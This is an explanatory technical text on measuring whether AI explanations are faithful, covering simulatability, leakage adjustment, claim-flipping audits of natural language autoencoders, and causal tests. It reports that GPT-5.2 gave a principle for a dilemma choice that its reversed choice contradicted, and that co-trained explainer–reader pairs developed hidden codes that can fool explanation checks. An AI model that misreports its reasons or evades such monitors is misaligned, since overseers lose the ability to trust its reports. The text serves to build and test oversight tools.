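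The result of the check depends on how the developer changes the inputs. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what it knows about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing real records that differ in at most two features. Even then, the average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes cases and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, so if an update changes the mix of test questions, the effect could be mistaken for a change in the explainer.

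Some of the remaining error comes from models giving different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

A positive gain shows that the explanations contain useful information about the model's behaviour, at least for the observers and changed inputs tested. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is right. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The models in this study had no obvious reason to misreport, so the results may not carry over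 to a model that is trying to hide something.

### Removing explanations that give the answer away

When the observer has to predict the model's output on the original input, an explanation can help just by restating that output. Hase and colleagues call this *leakage* of the label and designed *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) to control for it. The counterfactual test is less prone to leakage because the observer already knows the original answer, with or without the explanation.

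Their observer is a language model that makes three predictions of the output for each example: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An example is *leaking* if the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction. For each example $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation to the input corrects the prediction, −1 if it spoils it, and 0 otherwise. With $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking examples,

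$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{non-leaking}} g_i\right).$$

The following table uses constructed numbers for 100 examples.

| Group | Examples | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
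| All | 100 | 72 (72%) | 86 (86%) | +14 points |

The unadjusted gain is 14 points, but the LAS is only $\frac{1}{2}(20 - 10) = 5$ points. Explanations that don't give the output away make the observer 10 points worse.

The adjustment is incomplete because an explanation that only restates the output still gets credit in the leaking group whenever the observer would have predicted wrongly from the input alone. If every explanation restated the output, the non-leaking group would be empty and the score undefined. Small groups also make the score noisy. In the table, one more correct prediction in the non-leaking group would raise the LAS by 2.5 points. A developer should therefore report each group's result and size.

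The adjustment greatly changed the scores of two T5 models trained on the *e-SNLI* sentence pairs. Observers given the input and the explanation predicted a joint model's outputs with 93.7% accuracy and an explain-then-predict model's outputs with 93.9%, but the two models' LAS scores were −15.8 and +0.6. Human explanations scored +4.3. The joint model's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer, which the overall accuracy did not show.

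Most human explanations leak the answer, including about 85% of those for commonsense questions, so leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. But of the observer's three predictions, success at the one made from the explanation alone was most strongly associated with crowd workers' quality ratings. A developer who relies on such ratings may be rewarding explanations for stating the answer.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train against leakage. They updated the observer together with the explainer and gave each explanation $e$ the reward

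$$r = \alpha\,p(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\,p(\hat{y} \mid e),$$

which is high when the explanation helps alongside the input but is not enough by itself. In one model trained with gradients, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. Only one of the four LAS changes from this method was statistically significant, and that model's score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so its explanations were still harmful on this measure.

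### Changing the reader and flipping single claims

A good score can also depend on a code that only the co-trained reader understands, or on a few details that let the reader ignore everything else. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for both problems. The audit has four steps:

1. Change one specific claim in a description, such as "compass" to "mirror", and leave the rest alone.
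2. Measure how far the reconstruction score falls. If it falls by more than a set threshold, the claim is *grounded*, meaning that the reader depends on it.
3. Check whether the original claim was true of the text.
4. Repeat the test with an independent reader that has never trained on this explainer's descriptions.

The combination of grounding and truth matters more than either alone.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
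|---|---|---|
| **Flipping it lowers the score** | The reader uses correct content | The pair may be using a code |
| **Flipping it changes little** | The reader doesn't need the claim | The loss doesn't penalise the invention |

Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories built from templates, so the truth was known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, yet its reconstruction score was 0.94 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Flipping either false word lowered the score by about 0.1, while flipping her correct name lowered it by only 0.01. Codes like this, in which false words aid reconstruction, appeared in all five runs of standard training. With an independent reader, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due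 to a worse reader.

A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a different problem. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score and masking their content words left 4%, so the reader seems to use the general subject in ordinary English and ignore most details. This agrees with Denamganaï, who found little sign of a private code in a released NLA for the same model. The 2% is probably too low, because when an activation was known to contain a topic, a related test detected it only 28% of the time.

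Flipping claims works only if each edit changes the meaning of the target claim and leaves everything else alone. One language model that Dingeto tried changed only the target claim in 68.4% of cases, while another did so in 99.3%. The first model's oversized edits made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. Edits can also change too little. A judge in Denamganaï's study confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of one-claim edits, because some swapped in a near-synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits".

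The same audit works for an explainer whose output goes to a label reader. The developer changes "right lung" to "left lung" or "opacity" to "fluid" in the explanation and checks whether the reader's label changes. If it does, the reader relies on that claim, but this doesn't show that the original classifier relied on it.

Dingeto first tried rewarding the explainer for grounded claims. The reward rose because the explainer restructured its sentences, while a separate audit found no improvement. The proposed alternative, RECAP, instead trains the model whose activations the NLA describes. A developer chooses some content in advance, such as 64 words, and adds simple linear predictors that have to detect it from an activation. The model then trains on

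$$L = L_{\text{text}} + w\,L_{\text{content}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is its usual loss for predicting text, $L_{\text{content}}$ is the linear predictors' loss, and $w$ sets the weight. Afterwards the developer discards those predictors and fits new ones, called *probes*, to check that the content is readable.

In the artificial stories, the codes disappeared and new NLAs described the chosen content almost perfectly. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. But only 44% to 46% of the chosen words that a new NLA mentioned were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP.

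The probes are therefore more useful than the prose for checking a claim. Dingeto tested them against an adversary that replaces a true word with whichever false one best preserves the reconstruction score. Choosing the false word this way removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from the adversary's false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

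RECAP needs access to the model's training, and Dingeto tested it only on small models, mostly with a single run. RECAP also shows only that an activation contains the content. Altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may store a fact without using it.

### Changing what causes the prediction

If an update stops the X-ray classifier from using the hospital's marker, its explanations should change even on films where the label stays the same. Testing this requires changing something that affects both the label and the explanation. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found heat maps from trained and untrained networks can look the same.

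Karimi and colleagues compared 30,000 small image classifiers that differed in training settings, such as the optimiser and the method for choosing initial weights. They made heat maps with four common methods and measured, for each image, how much a change of setting altered the prediction and how much it altered the heat map. If a heat map explains the prediction, the two effects should be strongly correlated. For comparison, an artificial "explanation" that repeated the prediction gave a perfect correlation.

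A setting can also alter the heat map directly, rather than through the prediction. To estimate this direct influence, the team shuffled the predictions, recomputed the heat maps and measured the correlation again. The drop in correlation indicates how much of the influence had passed through the prediction. The drop was well below the ideal for every method, and it fell further short as the classifiers became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction.

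These classifiers had fewer than 5,000 parameters and their explanations were images, so the result is weak evidence about a language model's written explanations. Its interpretation is also open to doubt, because an influence on the explanation that bypasses the prediction isn't always a fault. Two classifiers can output the same label for different reasons, as with the earlier pair that used the opacity and the marker, and faithful explanations of them should differ.

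A developer can avoid this ambiguity by changing a known cause. One copy of the classifier trains on films where the marker goes with pneumonia, and another on films where it doesn't. The developer then covers the marker to confirm that only the first copy depends on it. If the explainer gives the same reason for both copies' predictions on the same film, it has failed. Guo and colleagues came close to this test with language models. They changed a model's behaviour during training and found that its explanations usually changed to match. Such a test can show that explanations fail to reflect a cause only if someone thought to change that cause.

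### Overclaiming, unfamiliar data and drift

An explainer that always names a conspicuous cue as the cause will score very well if the cue mattered in every test case. About half of the cases should therefore contain a cue that made no difference. Cases like these in the hint tests revealed this problem in the small model trained on CHIVE's explanations.

Developers should also count explanations that mislead every observer, because an average gain can hide them. Breaking the count down by feature helps locate the problem. In the breast cancer cases that Mayne and colleagues tested, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the changed input differed in radiation therapy as when it didn't. The degree of malignancy, which influenced the answers most, made little difference to this rate.

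Next, the developer repeats the checks on data from sources that were absent from training, not just on new examples from familiar sources. Dingeto found that RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen list, where the probe's AUC against random false words was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. A test restricted to the chosen words would not have shown this.

Training a model to explain itself can change its ordinary behaviour. To check for this, the developer gives the old and new versions the same everyday prompts, without asking for explanations, and compares the answers. Sampling the old version twice shows how much difference to expect from chance. If the behaviour has changed, any references measured on the old version may be out of date.

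Drift can also affect a separate reader of activations. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A simple map between the old and new activations restored them, so the information was still there. Removing RECAP's linear predictors and continuing to train had a worse effect. Accuracy at identifying one of 64 target words fell from 99% to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, even with newly fitted probes. Applying the extra loss on every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. If refitting the reader restores its score, the old reader was out of date; otherwise, the content has become harder to read from the activations.

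### From symptoms to causes

The same symptom can have different causes depending on how the explainer was updated. The causes below are the likely ones to investigate first.

| Symptom | Likely cause on the prediction route | Likely cause on the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations don't improve an observer's predictions | The reader could predict from the input and hardly used the explanation | The references describe the case, not the model |
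| Explanations help only when they give the output away | The loss rewards restating the output | The references follow templates that reveal the label |
| The score collapses with an independent reader | The explainer and its co-trained reader share a code | The new reader doesn't know the references' style or vocabulary |
| Flipping a specific claim changes nothing | Other words already give the reader what it needs | The references contain details that had no effect on the output |
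| The explanation stays the same when the cause changes | Another feature predicts the target equally well | The explainer imitates people's reasons, or the references are out of date |
| The explanation blames factors that had no effect | A fixed reader rewards confident or exaggerated claims | Nearly every reference names a cause |
| Performance falls on new sources of data | The reader and explainer rely on patterns specific to the training data | The references cover too few kinds of cause |
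| The model's ordinary answers change | The reward favours answers that are easier to predict | The explanation loss changes shared parameters without a penalty for drift |
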